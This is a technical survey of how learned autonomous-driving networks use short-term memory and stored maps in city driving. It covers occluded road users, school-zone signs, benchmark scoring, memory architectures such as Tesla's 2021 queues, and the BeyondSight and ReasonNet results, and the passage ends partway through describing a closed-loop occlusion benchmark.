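# Short-term memory and stored maps in learned driving systems: their limits and what they mean for city driving

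## What a car must know that it cannot currently see

A learned driving policy is a neural network that turns sensor input into a planned path or into steering, throttle and brake commands. Most policies learn by imitation. Engineers record an expert driver, human or simulated, and train the network to do what the expert did. The method dates back to at least 1988, when a small network named ALVINN steered from a camera and a laser range finder, as Chen, Wu and colleagues recount in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2023), a survey of more than 270 papers. Present-day cars carry several cameras, often with radar and with lidar, which measures distance by laser. These sensors show the street only as it is now. City driving also depends on things they can't show when the car must decide, because a van blocks the view, the car passed the sign two minutes ago, or nobody ever put up a sign.

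Chen and colleagues distinguish two designs. In a modular system, separate components handle perception (finding lanes and road users), prediction (estimating where those road users will go) and planning, and each passes finished results, such as boxes around cars, to the next. An end-to-end system is one program trained as a whole, from raw sensor data to plan, so training on planning errors also adjusts the perception layers. The network may still output detected objects along the way, so it need not be a black box. Some deployed systems sit between the two designs. The learned model described in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) fuses camera, lidar and radar input over time and passes on both recognisable objects and learned features that have no name. The design affects memory because, if perception passes on only a list of boxes, the planner receives nothing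 else from it. Learned features can carry more information, but it is harder to check whether they include a particular fact.

### Where a policy's knowledge can sit

A driving policy can draw on four stores of information. The first is current sensor input. The second is short-term memory, the features or states that the network carries over from recent moments of the same drive, usually for a few seconds. The memory horizon is how far back this memory reaches, in seconds or metres. The third is the network's weights, which hold what it learned in training, such as what a bicycle looks like or that a red octagon means stop. The weights stay the same from street to street until engineers retrain the network. The fourth is a persistent map, which is any store of information tied to places that outlasts a single drive, whether people drew it or a network wrote it.

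Imitation learning makes it easy to overlook the difference between these stores. Training compares the network's action with the expert's action on the same input, but the human expert knew more than that input shows. If the driver slowed down because of a sign ninety seconds back, the recording shows the car slowing for no visible reason. The network either learns nothing from the example or links the braking to some unrelated detail in the picture.

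Planning theory calls this situation partial observability. The basic model, the Markov decision process, assumes an agent that knows the full state of the world, chooses an action and collects a reward. In the partially observable version the agent receives only observations, which are noisy and incomplete, so it has to decide from the history of what it has observed, as *Improving Automated Driving through POMDP Planning with Human Internal States* (2020) explains. Planners usually compress that history into a belief, meaning a probability for every state the world might be in, and update it at each step:

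$$b'(s') \propto \sum_s Z(o \mid s,a,s')\,T(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

$b(s)$ is the old probability of state $s$, $T$ is the chance that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and $Z$ is the chance of then observing $o$. The update moves every possibility forward in time, then gives more weight to the ones that fit the latest sensor reading.

When a cyclist rides behind a parked van, the camera shows the van and an empty road, just as it would if there had never been a cyclist. A policy that uses only the current image must act the same way in both cases, and in one of them it will be wrong. A policy can distinguish the cases by keeping a belief, an estimate of what is probably there based on earlier images as well as the current one. The cyclist's estimated position moves forward behind the van at riding speed, and not seeing the cyclist doesn't make this estimate less likely, since the van would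 hide them anyway. If several seconds pass and nobody comes out at the far end, the probability should shift towards the cyclist having stopped or turned off.

*Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* (2023) stresses that exact beliefs take a lot of computation. Most driving networks use a learned short-term memory instead. A belief also needs a starting value, which a stored map can provide for the fixed parts of a street. Stored map information is therefore called a map prior when a network receives it as one input, which live sensor data may confirm or override.

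### Five classes of fact

The facts a city driver needs differ in when, if ever, this particular car could have seen them.

Some of what a car must know is visible now, such as a pedestrian on the crossing or the colour of the light. Current input covers these almost entirely, though a little memory helps because a single still image does not show how fast anything is moving.

Some road users that a car cannot currently see were visible seconds ago, like a cyclist who is now behind a van. This is called occlusion, when another object blocks a sensor's view, and it is common. *BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed nuScenes, a public collection of recorded city drives, and found that at any moment about 30% of road users returned no lidar or radar signal, many of them close to the car. That figure includes road users who were out of range, and it does not measure how many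 mattered to the car's next move. Even a small fraction of them would add up to many hidden pedestrians over a day of driving.

A school-zone sign is the standard example of something a car saw minutes ago and still needs to know. According to the California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook*, drivers within 500 feet of a school must keep to 25 mph when children are outside or crossing the street, and some zones have limits as low as 15 mph. A car covers 500 feet in about fourteen seconds at 25 mph, but it can take several minutes in a line of parents' cars at the end of the school day. By then, nothing in view may show whether the limit is 15 or 25 mph. The car could use either a memory that reaches back minutes or a map that includes the zone.

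Other facts could only have been learned on an earlier trip or from another car. For example, a lane may split shortly before a junction, with the left branch for turning only, while a queue of cars hides the painted arrows. A commuter who knows this moves over early, but a driver new to the road finds out only at the front of the queue. *SEPT* (Pei, Shan and colleagues, 2025) shows a recorded scene of this type, in which a bus at an intersection fills most of the front camera's view. A network using only live images gets the road layout wrong, while the paper's version, which also receives an ordinary road map, gets it right. This is a single scene, chosen to illustrate the method. Waymo (2020) describes two less obvious cases: whether the cross traffic has a stop sign, and which kerb cuts in front of shuttered shops are real driveways that a car might come out of.

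The last class consists of facts that the site does not show. San Francisco has areas called Safety Zones where passengers get on and off buses and streetcars, and a driver may pass a bus stopped at one at no more than 10 mph. Markers or raised buttons on the road show where the zone is, but the speed limit is normally not posted. The rule is state law, although Waymo offered it as an example of how traffic law differs between cities. Section 21756 of the Vehicle Code, in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, covers any bus that has stopped at a safety zone to pick up or drop off passengers. A network could store a statewide rule in its weights, provided the drivers it learned from obeyed it, while a rule that changes at the city limit fits better on a map. Waymo wrote the zones into its map.

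### Kinds of map, and what "mapless" means

An HD (high-definition) map records lane lines, kerbs, signals and traffic rules at roughly centimetre accuracy. *Exploring HD Mapping that Scales* (Bateman, Xu and colleagues, 2024), from the driverless-vehicle company Nuro, describes the usual ingredients: grids that mark drivable ground, chains of line segments for kerbs and lane lines, and 3D boxes for objects such as traffic signals. The car also has to find its own position on the map, which is called localisation. Satellite positioning is unreliable in dense city streets, so Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, located their car to within 10 cm by comparing live lidar with a lidar map they had built in advance.

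A navigation map, also called a standard-definition (SD) map in research papers, is the kind used in phones. It records the centrelines of roads and how they connect, but not exact lane geometry. Online mapping uses the car's sensors to map lane lines, kerbs and crossings as it drives, without stored geometry. A stored map is called stale when it no longer matches the road.

A "mapless" car usually still uses a map. Pei and colleagues define the term as driving without HD maps, and such a car still follows a route that a program computed on a navigation map. Even Tesla, whose chief executive spent years calling map-reliant systems brittle, has depended on other companies' maps and is now building its own, as Lambert reports in *Tesla now says it needs its own maps for FSD* (2026). Waymo (2026), which does use HD maps, treats them as one more input alongside the sensors. The practical disagreement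 is therefore over how much map detail to store and how far to trust it.

### The argument for a stored map

The case for giving a learned policy a persistent map has five premises:

1. Some facts that decide the right action are out of view when the car must act.
2. Some of these facts lie beyond the policy's memory horizon.
3. Lengthening the short-term memory alone does not recover them cheaply or reliably.
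4. A persistent map can supply them.
5. A stale map can mislead.

If all five hold, a city car should carry a stored map and also have the means to overrule it.

However long a car's memory of the current drive is, it cannot contain anything the car has not passed on that drive, such as a lane split hidden under a queue of cars. The dispute is about facts from seconds or minutes ago. A longer memory could in principle retain these, but it is unclear how many resources that would take and whether the older information would still be reliable. *Not All History Helps* (2026) argues that for planning, the amount of retained history matters less than whether it is still reliable.

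A map records only things that stay put, so it can replace a long memory of signs but not a short memory of people, such as the cyclist behind the van. Maps can also go out of date. Bateman and colleagues report that away from construction sites, many mapped features stayed the same for months or years. They also found that networks trained to combine an old map with live sensing struggled to reject the map after a major change, such as a rebuilt intersection. Because changes are rare, a map stays useful, but the network has few real examples from which to learn when to ignore it.

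The most obvious objection to this argument is that people new to a city mostly cope by following directions on a phone and slowing down where the view is poor. Perhaps, then, missing facts make trips slower and less comfortable but seldom less safe, and better use of live images would make up for most of them. This objection has some merit, but those visitors still use a navigation map. They also miss turn lanes and misjudge school zones, and a fleet running the same software would repeat the mistake at the same spot every day.

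### How researchers score driving policies

nuScenes contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, with object labels twice a second. Its main perception score is mean average precision, or mAP. A detection counts as correct if its centre lies within a set distance of the true centre on the ground. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, recall is the share of real objects that the network found, and average precision (AP) is the normalised area under the curve of one against the other, leaving out the part where either is below 10%. The mean runs over all $N$ object classes (ten in nuScenes) and over four matching distances, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres:

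$$\text{mAP} = \frac{1}{4N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(\text{AP}_{k,\,0.5} + \text{AP}_{k,\,1} + \text{AP}_{k,\,2} + \text{AP}_{k,\,4}\right)$$

Papers report the score on a scale of 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. Work on online mapping uses the same scheme with a distance between curves. The standard nuScenes version gives no credit for tracking a fully hidden road user and, as Papais and colleagues point out, counts such a detection as an error.

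Planning is scored in open-loop or closed-loop tests. An open-loop test compares the plan with a recording, so the policy's actions don't affect what happens next, as they do in a closed-loop test. The most common open-loop measure is displacement error, or L2, the average distance in metres between the planned positions and those the recorded driver reached. Another is collision rate, the share of plans that would have hit a road user in the recording. L2 takes little computation but is a poor guide to driving quality. Merging now and merging later may both be fine, yet a plan scores worse if it differs from the driver's choice. About three quarters of the nuScenes dataset is straight driving, and *NAVSIM* (2024) notes that "blind" networks, which receive the car's own past motion and no images, matched the best displacement scores of the time. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop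 Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared seven methods and found no significant correlation between L2 and closed-loop driving. UniAD, a much-cited end-to-end network, had the lowest L2 error of the seven and the second-worst driving score.

NAVSIM itself is a compromise. From real recordings it gives the policy at most 1.5 seconds of past frames and a route command of left, straight or right, and asks for a single four-second plan. A simple simulation rolls that plan forward while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, and the result is the PDM score:

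$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C} + 5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

The PDM score drops to zero if the car hits a road user (NC, no at-fault collision) or leaves drivable ground (DAC). Otherwise it is a weighted average of time-to-collision, comfort and progress along the route. NAVSIM also discards easy scenes, which cuts the score of a car that simply holds its speed and heading from 79% to 22%, while human drivers reach 95%. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between PDM score and closed-loop driving, far better than L2's, but based on eight methods. One very cautious method placed third on NAVSIM and fifth in closed loop, where driving too slowly is penalized.

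In a closed-loop test, the car's plan affects what happens next. The usual closed-loop test, Bench2Drive, runs 220 short routes with 44 kinds of scenario in the CARLA simulator. Its driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light, so a policy that finishes a route but does both gets 42. The final score is the average over routes. Success rate is the share of routes completed without any infraction. Papers follow two versions of the rules, and the Hydra-NeXt network scored 65.89 under one and 73.86 under the other, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

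The test program may also account for part of the score. Bench2Drive tells every policy where the route leads, and its default controller sometimes overrides the policy and steers towards the next route point. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) ran a dummy car that ignored all its sensors, held 5 metres per second and steered for that point. On a ten-route subset it scored 48.57, against 53.42 for UniAD and 52.37 for VAD, another widely cited network. When they switched off the steering override, UniAD dropped to 19.76 and VAD's score did not change. The route line is map knowledge, and following it at a constant speed scored nearly as high on those ten routes as two networks that used cameras.

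These tests also cover very little time. *Judge, Then Drive* (2026) puts Bench2Drive's routes at about 150 metres, which the dummy car would cover in half a minute. A nuScenes scene lasts 20 seconds, and NAVSIM provides 1.5 seconds of history, so none of the three can test whether a car remembers a sign it passed two minutes ago. Version 2 of the CARLA Leaderboard, an older closed-loop test, has routes long enough to test this, averaging more than 8 km.

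## How driving networks remember the last few seconds

A single camera frame does not show which of two waiting cars reached the junction first, so nearly every current driving network also uses information from recent moments. Engineers build this short-term memory in four main ways: they stack past frames, carry a top-down grid of the surroundings forward, pass object queries from one moment to the next, or feed a long stretch of video to a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Many systems combine these designs. For city driving, the important differences are which information each design discards and what makes keeping more of it computationally demanding.

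### Stacking past frames

The simplest design stores the last few frames and feeds them to the network with the current one. Each new frame replaces the oldest. The car usually stores each frame as features, the numbers an image network has already extracted from it, so it does not have to process old images again.

A network that stores a fixed window of recent frames loses little information from the frames inside the window, but it loses each frame completely once that frame drops out. A lane arrow visible only in the oldest frame is available in full at one step and gone at the next, whether or not the car still needs it. The amount of data grows with the number of frames times the number of cameras, so engineers keep the window short or keep only some of the frames in it.

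In the driver-assistance software openpilot, a small transformer chooses the car's actions using 2 seconds of context at 5 frames per second, or about ten frames (comma, *openpilot 0.11*, 2026). The software runs at 20 frames per second on the road, so only about one frame in four enters this history. The history has to match the learned simulator used in training, which produces 5 frames per second to save computation (comma, *openpilot 0.9.9*).

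A video model also needs some way to represent the order of its frames. The model in *VaViM and VaVAM* (Bartoccioni, Ramzi and colleagues, 2025), built at the car-parts supplier Valeo, accepts up to eight frames and learns a separate time marker for each place in the sequence. This preserves the order of events, but a ninth frame would have no marker. *VLDrive* (2025) describes an approach that needs less computation. The network stores a fixed number of frames, averages them and uses the result to adjust the features of the current one, so later layers handle about as much data as they would for a single frame. However, a plain average does not record the order of the stored frames, which may be what matters at a junction.

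A compromise is to keep older frames in less detail. The planner in *PlanWAM* (2026) starts with 16 vectors for each image from four cameras at four moments, or 256 in total. It then reduces this to 128 by allotting each camera 4, 4, 8 and 16 vectors, from the oldest moment to the newest.

### Carrying a top-down grid forward

Many driving networks merge their sensors into bird's-eye-view features, an internal grid that covers the ground around the car as if from above. Each cell holds a list of numbers describing one patch of ground. Instead of storing a series of old grids, a network can keep a single grid and update it at every step:

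$$G_t = f\big(I_t,\; W(G_{t-1}, \Delta_t)\big)$$

$G_t$ is the grid at time $t$, $I_t$ is the current sensor input and $\Delta_t$ is the car's movement since the last step. $W$ shifts and rotates the old grid to make up for that movement, and $f$ is the learned update that combines the result with the current input.

Without the correction, old and new information would land in different cells. At 25 mph a car travels 5.6 metres in half a second, so a manhole cover that was 20 metres ahead is now 14.4 metres ahead, and $W$ has to move its features 5.6 metres toward the car. This requires a good estimate of the car's movement. A heading error of one degree shifts a point 50 metres away almost 0.9 metres to the side, which is nearly two cells in a grid with half-metre cells. Small errors like this build up over repeated steps.

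The correction aligns only stationary objects. A car crossing the junction at 25 mph has moved 5.6 metres since the last step, but its old features are still in the cells it has left. The update has to learn to find those features in nearby cells, or the grid will keep a trail of them behind every moving vehicle.

The memory and computation a grid needs depend on its number of cells, not on how much time has passed. A grid that covers 100 by 100 metres in half-metre cells has 40,000 of them, and doubling its length and width makes 160,000. Because the grid covers a fixed area around the car, it drops whatever falls outside that area. If it reaches 50 metres behind the car, a sign that the car passes at 25 mph leaves the grid about 4.5 seconds later.

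Information in the grid can in principle last much longer, because it isn't dropped after a set time. But every update rewrites the cells, and training determines what is kept. A network trained on 20-second clips, the length of a nuScenes scene, gets no benefit in training from keeping information for 60 seconds.

### Passing queries from frame to frame

A grid uses as many numbers for a cell of empty asphalt as for one containing a pedestrian. Queries avoid this because each is a learned vector that stands for one object, map element or candidate plan. A network can pass a query on using a fraction of the computing resources needed for a whole grid.

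For objects, each query usually gathers evidence from the current images and estimates a position, velocity, type and confidence score. The network keeps the highest-scoring queries and moves each one to where its object should be at the next step, based on the car's motion and the object's estimated velocity. At that step, the network adds fresh queries to detect road users that have just appeared. Because every object has its own velocity, this design follows moving traffic more naturally than a shifted grid does.

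The memory and computation required grow with the number of queries and past steps that the network stores. The network loses anything that no query represents, such as an object it never detected or a faded road arrow it was not trained to find. It also drops queries with low scores, so it may forget a cyclist when a van blocks its view.

Planning queries stand for paths that the car itself might take, and they help it stick to a manoeuvre instead of changing its mind several times a second. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MomADv2*, store the planning queries from a number of past steps, along with the candidate paths that belonged to them and the route command at the time (left, straight or right). When the network plans again, it looks among the stored candidates for the one that best matches each new candidate, after allowing for the time between them. The match from $k$ steps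 ago then gets the weight

$$\phi_k = m_k\, e^{-d_k/\alpha}\, e^{-k/\beta}$$

Here $d_k$ is the distance between the old path and the new one, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly the weight falls with distance and with age. If two plans match equally well, one that is $\beta$ steps older gets about 37% as much weight. The factor $m_k$ is 0 if the command was different, if the sequence of frames has a break or if the store has no query for that step, and 1 otherwise. A plan for going straight therefore has no influence once the command changes to a left turn.

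Song and colleagues add two safeguards. If only a few past plans qualify, the network reduces the overall influence of memory. It also stores each query as it was before memory altered it, because otherwise errors in one plan could carry into the next and grow. StableDrive, the planner in *Not All History Helps*, carries over only the plan from the previous step, weighted by how reliable it seems. A planning query holds an intention and very little about the street, so none of these methods would recover a forgotten sign.

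### Feeding a long video to a transformer

The newest designs do without a grid and without explicit objects. They cut each image into tokens, the small units that a transformer processes, and put the tokens from all cameras and all recent moments into one long sequence. The network works out for itself which old tokens matter. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-aligned Token Compression for Long-Context Autonomous Driving*, a paper from NVIDIA, give the length of that sequence as

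$$N = T \times N_{\text{cam}} \times N_{\text{img}}$$

where $T$ is the number of moments, $N_{\text{cam}}$ the number of cameras and $N_{\text{img}}$ the number of tokens per image. They use two cameras, 160 tokens per image and four moments per second, so one second of history takes 1,280 tokens and five seconds take 6,400. In a standard transformer every token can attend to every other, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the length. Five times the history means 25 times the pairs, about 41 million instead of 1.6 million.

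The measured slowdown was smaller, since not all of the work grows with the square of the number of images. On an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip, a network with 2 seconds of history (18 images) took 499 milliseconds to produce a plan. With 5 seconds (40 images) it took 1,254 milliseconds. A car at 25 mph travels 14 metres in that time, so the uncompressed version is too slow for driving in traffic.

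Liang and colleagues compress the older images. Images from the latest second keep all 160 tokens each, those from the 1.25 seconds before that get 10, and those from the oldest 2.75 seconds get only 2. The total is 1,424 tokens, and the network produces a plan in 377 milliseconds, faster than the uncompressed network does with 2 seconds of history.

Two tokens can hold very little of an image, so what goes into them matters a great deal. At an all-way stop, for example, the driver who arrived first goes first. If the other car arrived three seconds ago, a 2-second window no longer includes its arrival, and in this layout that moment falls in the most heavily compressed part of the history. The compression is trained together with the planner so that it keeps such facts. During training, one component condenses the path the human driver went on to take into one of 20 codes, and another has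 to predict that code from the compressed history alone. If the compression has dropped the arrival order, the prediction comes out wrong, and training adjusts the compression.

*MindVLA-U1* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a system from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, instead gives the transformer only the current frame and a short summary of the past. After each frame, the network writes a small set of summary tokens to a fixed-size queue, replacing the oldest set once the queue is full. Before reading a set, the network adjusts it for how far the car has moved since the set was written. Errors on the current frame also train the summary written one frame earlier, so the network learns to store what the next step will need. The images, text prompt and memory together take up about 624 tokens per step, however long the drive has lasted.

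Some information from a set can remain after the set is dropped from this queue, because the network reads the old summaries before it writes a new one and can copy facts forward. Whether a particular fact is kept through many copies depends on training. Results are mixed on whether any of these longer memories improve driving.

### Tesla's two queues of 2021

Tesla described a combination of these ideas at its AI Day in August 2021. Andrej Karpathy, who then led the Autopilot vision team, said that the company's network had until recently treated every instant separately. It merged images from eight cameras into one top-down picture of the road, but it could not determine whether a car was parked or moving, or whether it was still there after a truck had pulled in front of it. Predicting the road ahead could also depend on signs or markings that the Tesla had passed 50 metres earlier.

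Tesla stored features in two queues, which differed only in when they added an entry. Each entry combined the merged camera features with the car's speed and acceleration and a code for position.

- The time-based queue added one about every 27 milliseconds, roughly once per frame for cameras running at 36 frames a second.
- The distance-based queue added one each time the car had travelled a fixed distance, about a metre.

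Karpathy explained the need for time-based entries with the example of a busy junction. When cross traffic briefly hides the vehicles behind it, the network can use entries from a moment earlier, when those vehicles were in view. His example for distance-based entries was a red light. The car may have passed the arrows and signs that show which lane turns and which goes straight long before it reached the light, and a queue based on time alone could lose them while the car waits.

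During a 90-second red light, the time-based queue takes in more than 3,300 new entries, nearly all showing the same view. Unless the queue can hold more entries than that, which would take a lot of computing resources, every entry from the approach has dropped out by the time the light turns green. The distance-based queue adds nothing while the car is stopped, so it still holds the entries showing the arrows from the approach.

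For the same reason, the distance-based queue is a poor record of traffic. At 25 mph it adds an entry about every 90 milliseconds, which is often enough to track other cars. At 3 mph in a line of traffic, it adds one about every three quarters of a second, and when the car stops at the light, it adds none. Dozens of cars may then cross the junction without being recorded. After a minute and a half at the light, the latest entry still shows other vehicles where they were when the car stopped.

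So each queue made up for the other's weakness. The time-based queue drops anything older than its window, however important. The distance-based queue keeps its record of the street while the car is stopped but doesn't record what moves during the stop, and it also drops old entries once the car has driven far enough.

A component then combined the entries over time. Tesla tried several types, including transformers, and Karpathy said the team particularly liked a recurrent network, which updates a stored state at each step. Its state was laid out as a grid over the road surface, and as the car drove, the network updated only the cells near the car and within view. When another vehicle blocked part of the road, the network could learn to wait to update those cells until it had a clear view.

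Tesla has since replaced this design. In 2021 the network produced an explicit model of the surroundings, with lanes, kerbs and vehicles, and a separate planning program used it to choose a path. In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI, described a single network that goes from video to steering and acceleration and had been driving the cars for several years. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) did not mention the queues, so they may or may not survive in some form inside the new network. The red-light problem that made them necessary still affects any memory based on time alone.

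### What Tesla's two billion tokens measure

In the same talk Elluswamy used the size of the input to explain why end-to-end driving is hard. The example assumed seven cameras, 36 frames per second, 5 megapixels per frame and 30 seconds of history, figures that the technology site KOCPC also reported, and patches of 5 by 5 pixels. The product is

$$\frac{7 \times 36 \times 5{,}000{,}000 \times 30}{5 \times 5} \approx 1.5 \text{ billion patches}$$

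Elluswamy rounded this up to two billion tokens. With eight cameras, which some Teslas have, the video figure would be 1.7 billion. The other inputs hardly change the total. Thirty seconds of sound at 48,000 samples per second adds 1.4 million, and motion readings taken 100 times per second add 3,000.

The number also depends heavily on patch size. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a common size in image networks, the same video would come to about 150 million. In a February 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) noted that the count depends on how one divides up the data.

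The figure measures how much data the cameras produce in 30 seconds, not how much of it the network still holds at the end. With patches of 5 by 5 pixels, one 5-megapixel frame makes 200,000 patches, while NVIDIA's experiments used 160 tokens per image. To relate 1.5 billion patches to each other, a plain transformer would have to compare more than $10^{18}$ pairs, which a car's computer cannot do several times a second. Tesla's network must therefore discard or compress nearly all of its input at an early stage, but Elluswamy does not explain how in his talks. It might keep detailed features for two seconds and a rough summary for thirty, or do something quite different.

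The 30 seconds is a round number used as an example, not a measurement of how far back a Tesla's memory reaches. Elluswamy said in February that a car at a stop sign has to remember who got there first, that in theory one might want an unlimited history, and that 30 seconds is not necessarily enough. In June 2026, in another talk with the same title, he said the figures were an illustration and "not the exact configuration".

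### How far back the windows reach

At 25 mph a car covers about 11.2 metres per second, so a 4-second window reaches back about 45 metres and a 30-second window about 335 metres. A school-zone sign 400 metres back is outside both windows because the car passed it about 36 seconds ago.

Slower traffic makes this worse. At a steady 25 mph, a 30-second window would still include a sign at the start of California's 500-foot (152-metre) school zone when the car reaches the school. In traffic averaging 5 mph, the same stretch takes 68 seconds, and the sign drops out of the window before the car is halfway there.

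A queue that adds one entry per metre needs 400 entries to reach back 400 metres, at any speed. A queue that adds one every 27 milliseconds needs about 1,300 entries to reach that far at 25 mph and 6,600 at 5 mph. Storing signs and lane markings by distance therefore takes fewer entries, but a car that used only a distance-based queue would handle the traffic around it badly.

Most published systems use history windows much shorter than 30 seconds. Liang and colleagues describe 1 to 2 seconds as standard. They test versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving model with 1 and 2 seconds of history and extend the window to 5 seconds in their own system, COMPACT-VA. Alpamayo's reasoning version, Alpamayo-R1, takes in the last 2 seconds of video and motion, according to the newsletter article *Training Cars to Reason*.

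| System | Recent history it receives | Distance at a steady 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo test versions in Liang and colleagues | 1 s and 2 s | 11 m and 22 m |
| Entries to the NAVSIM benchmark | at most 1.5 s | 17 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 (2025) | 2 s | 22 m |
| *openpilot 0.11* (2026) | 2 s | 22 m |
| COMPACT-VA (2026) | 5 s | 56 m |
| Tesla's illustration (2025) | 30 s | 335 m |

Liang and colleagues argue that many decisions at junctions depend on what other drivers did in the last 5 to 10 seconds. By that standard, most of these windows are too short even for an all-way stop. Liang and colleagues distinguish this short-term memory from memory for a whole route, which they do not try to provide.

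For other systems, history length is given in frames, which can be converted to seconds only if the frame rate is known. Eight frames reach back 3.5 seconds at two frames per second but only 0.35 seconds at twenty. Networks that keep rewriting a grid or a summary, such as MindVLA-U1, may have no fixed horizon. To find out how long such a network remembers a sign, an engineer would have to drive it past one and measure how many seconds later the sign still changes the plan.

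## Road users hidden from view

When a pedestrian walks behind a parked van, a driving network has to keep representing someone its sensors can no longer detect. This ability is object permanence. Papais and colleagues define it as a requirement on what the network represents at each moment:

$$o_i(t) = 0 \;\text{ and }\; \max_{s<t} o_i(s) = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad i \in M(t)$$

Here $o_i(t)$ is 1 if lidar or radar gets any return from road user $i$ at time $t$, and 0 otherwise. $M(t)$ is the set of road users for whom the network holds an entry at that time. The network must keep an entry for any hidden road user the car has detected before. The definition sets no time limit, does not require the entry to be in the right place, and leaves out road users the car has never detected.

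Filling in a few missed frames is easier than tracking someone hidden from view. A detector may miss a plainly visible pedestrian in one frame because of glare, then detect them again in the next. Combining frames works here because new evidence arrives within a fraction of a second. When a pedestrian is behind a van, no new evidence arrives for seconds, and the network has to estimate their movement without it.

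Recognising a person when they reappear is not enough either. Van Hoorick (2023) explains in *Tracking Through Containers and Occluders in the Wild* that tracking programs can drop a hidden object and link it to its old identity when it reappears. This keeps the identity right in the log, but the planner has nobody to slow down for during the gap. Programs that do keep a position for a hidden object mostly move it forward at constant velocity.

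### How a planner loses a pedestrian

SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner that represents road users as queries, can lose track of a pedestrian who walks behind a parked van towards a crossing. While the pedestrian is visible, one query stores their position, velocity and a high confidence score. When the van hides them, the network moves the query forward and checks the camera image at that spot. The image now shows the side of the van, so the score falls.

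The network also lowers the confidence of carried-over queries at every step. If it multiplied the score by 0.6 each time, a query that started at 0.9 and got no support from the images would fall to 0.19 after three steps, or 1.5 seconds at two frames per second. The planning part stores only the 50 highest-scoring road users from each of the last four frames. On a busy street, parked cars can take a hidden pedestrian's place among the 50, and after about two seconds no stored frame includes the pedestrian. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s takes four seconds to pass a 5.6-metre van. By then the planner has no record of anyone near the crossing, so it plans to drive through.

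Training encourages models to ignore hidden road users, because the standard nuScenes labels, like the standard score, leave out road users with no lidar or radar returns. When Papais and colleagues gave SparseDrive a better way to carry queries forward but kept the standard labels, its mAP on hidden road users stayed at 0. Adding labels for hidden road users without changing the network raised it to only 0.021. Making both changes raised it to 0.126.

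### BeyondSight

BeyondSight extends SparseDrive and updates its estimates of road users in three stages. The first moves the previous queries forward using only their history and predicted motion. It does not use the images, so a view of the van's side cannot erase the pedestrian. The second is SparseDrive's normal detector, which uses the images and trains only on visible road users. The third compares the two results for each road user, keeps the more confident one and refines it. It also estimates whether the road user is currently visible, as a separate output from whether they exist.

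To train and test this, Papais and colleagues extended the nuScenes labels from 932,000 boxes to 1.33 million. About two thirds of the added boxes were already in the dataset, but the standard procedure discards them because no sensor return falls inside. The researchers generated the rest by filling in the path between two sightings or, for road users who never reappeared, by forecasting it. They checked the method by hiding road users who were visible. Its average error was 0.14 metres for gaps of up to two seconds and 1.11 metres for gaps of four to six seconds. The test allows a larger position error the longer someone has been hidden.

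BeyondSight scored 0.249 mAP on hidden road users, while SparseDrive scored 0. On visible ones the two were close, at 0.421 and 0.415. However, about a third of the reference positions for hidden road users are estimates, mostly from a forecasting network adapted from SparseDrive, so the score on hidden road users partly measures whether two related networks agree. BeyondSight's extra stages slow the network only from 6.1 to 6.0 frames per second on a desktop graphics card.

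The planning comparison is open-loop and includes six earlier networks:

| Network | Average L2 error (m) | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 2.11 | 0.71 |
| UniAD | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| VAD | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| SparseDrive | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| MomAD | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| BridgeAD | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| BeyondSight | 0.54 | 0.07 |

BeyondSight uses the same planner as SparseDrive, so its lower error comes from better information about road users. But the 150 validation scenes contain only about 6,000 labelled moments, so a difference of 0.01 percentage points in collision rate amounts to less than one plan. Papais and colleagues also picked out 600 moments when a hidden road user was heading close to the car's path. In these, BeyondSight cut the L2 error from 0.64 to 0.56 metres and the collision rate from 0.163 to 0.08. If those rates are percentages, as in the main comparison, the higher one amounts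 to about one collision in 600 plans. The evidence that BeyondSight represents hidden people is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it avoids hitting them.

Its performance also falls quickly with time. Papais and colleagues grouped the results by how long a road user had been undetectable:

| Time hidden | mAP on hidden road users | Hidden road users the network kept | Predictions of hidden road users that matched nobody |
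|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 s | 0.307 | 62% | 85% |
| 2–4 s | 0.230 | 53% | 89% |
| 4–6 s | 0.219 | 35% | 98% |

After four seconds, roughly the time it takes to walk past the van, BeyondSight has lost about two thirds of the people it should still represent.

### ReasonNet and closed-loop tests

An earlier project, *ReasonNet* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), tested memory for hidden road users in closed loop, where losing a pedestrian can lead to a simulated collision. It combines a memory with a network that infers hidden hazards from how other road users behave. The memory has a short-term part, which holds top-down features from the last four stored frames, and a long-term part. When a frame leaves the short-term part, the system saves only features that probably belong to an object or that it has used often. The inference network relates road users to each other and to the street, then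 estimates which patches of ground will be occupied over the next two seconds. If a car ahead brakes for no visible reason, for example, the network can raise the probability that somebody is in front of that car.

Shao and colleagues also built a benchmark, Driving in Occlusion Simulation (DOS), in the CARLA simulator. It has four kinds of scenario with 25 cases each. In two, the hazard is visible at first and then hidden. One has a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars, and the other has a truck intermittently blocking the view of oncoming traffic during a left turn. In the other two kinds, the hazard stays hidden, but the vehicles ahead brake for it. For the experiment below, the team used five cases of each kind for training and the other 20 for testing.

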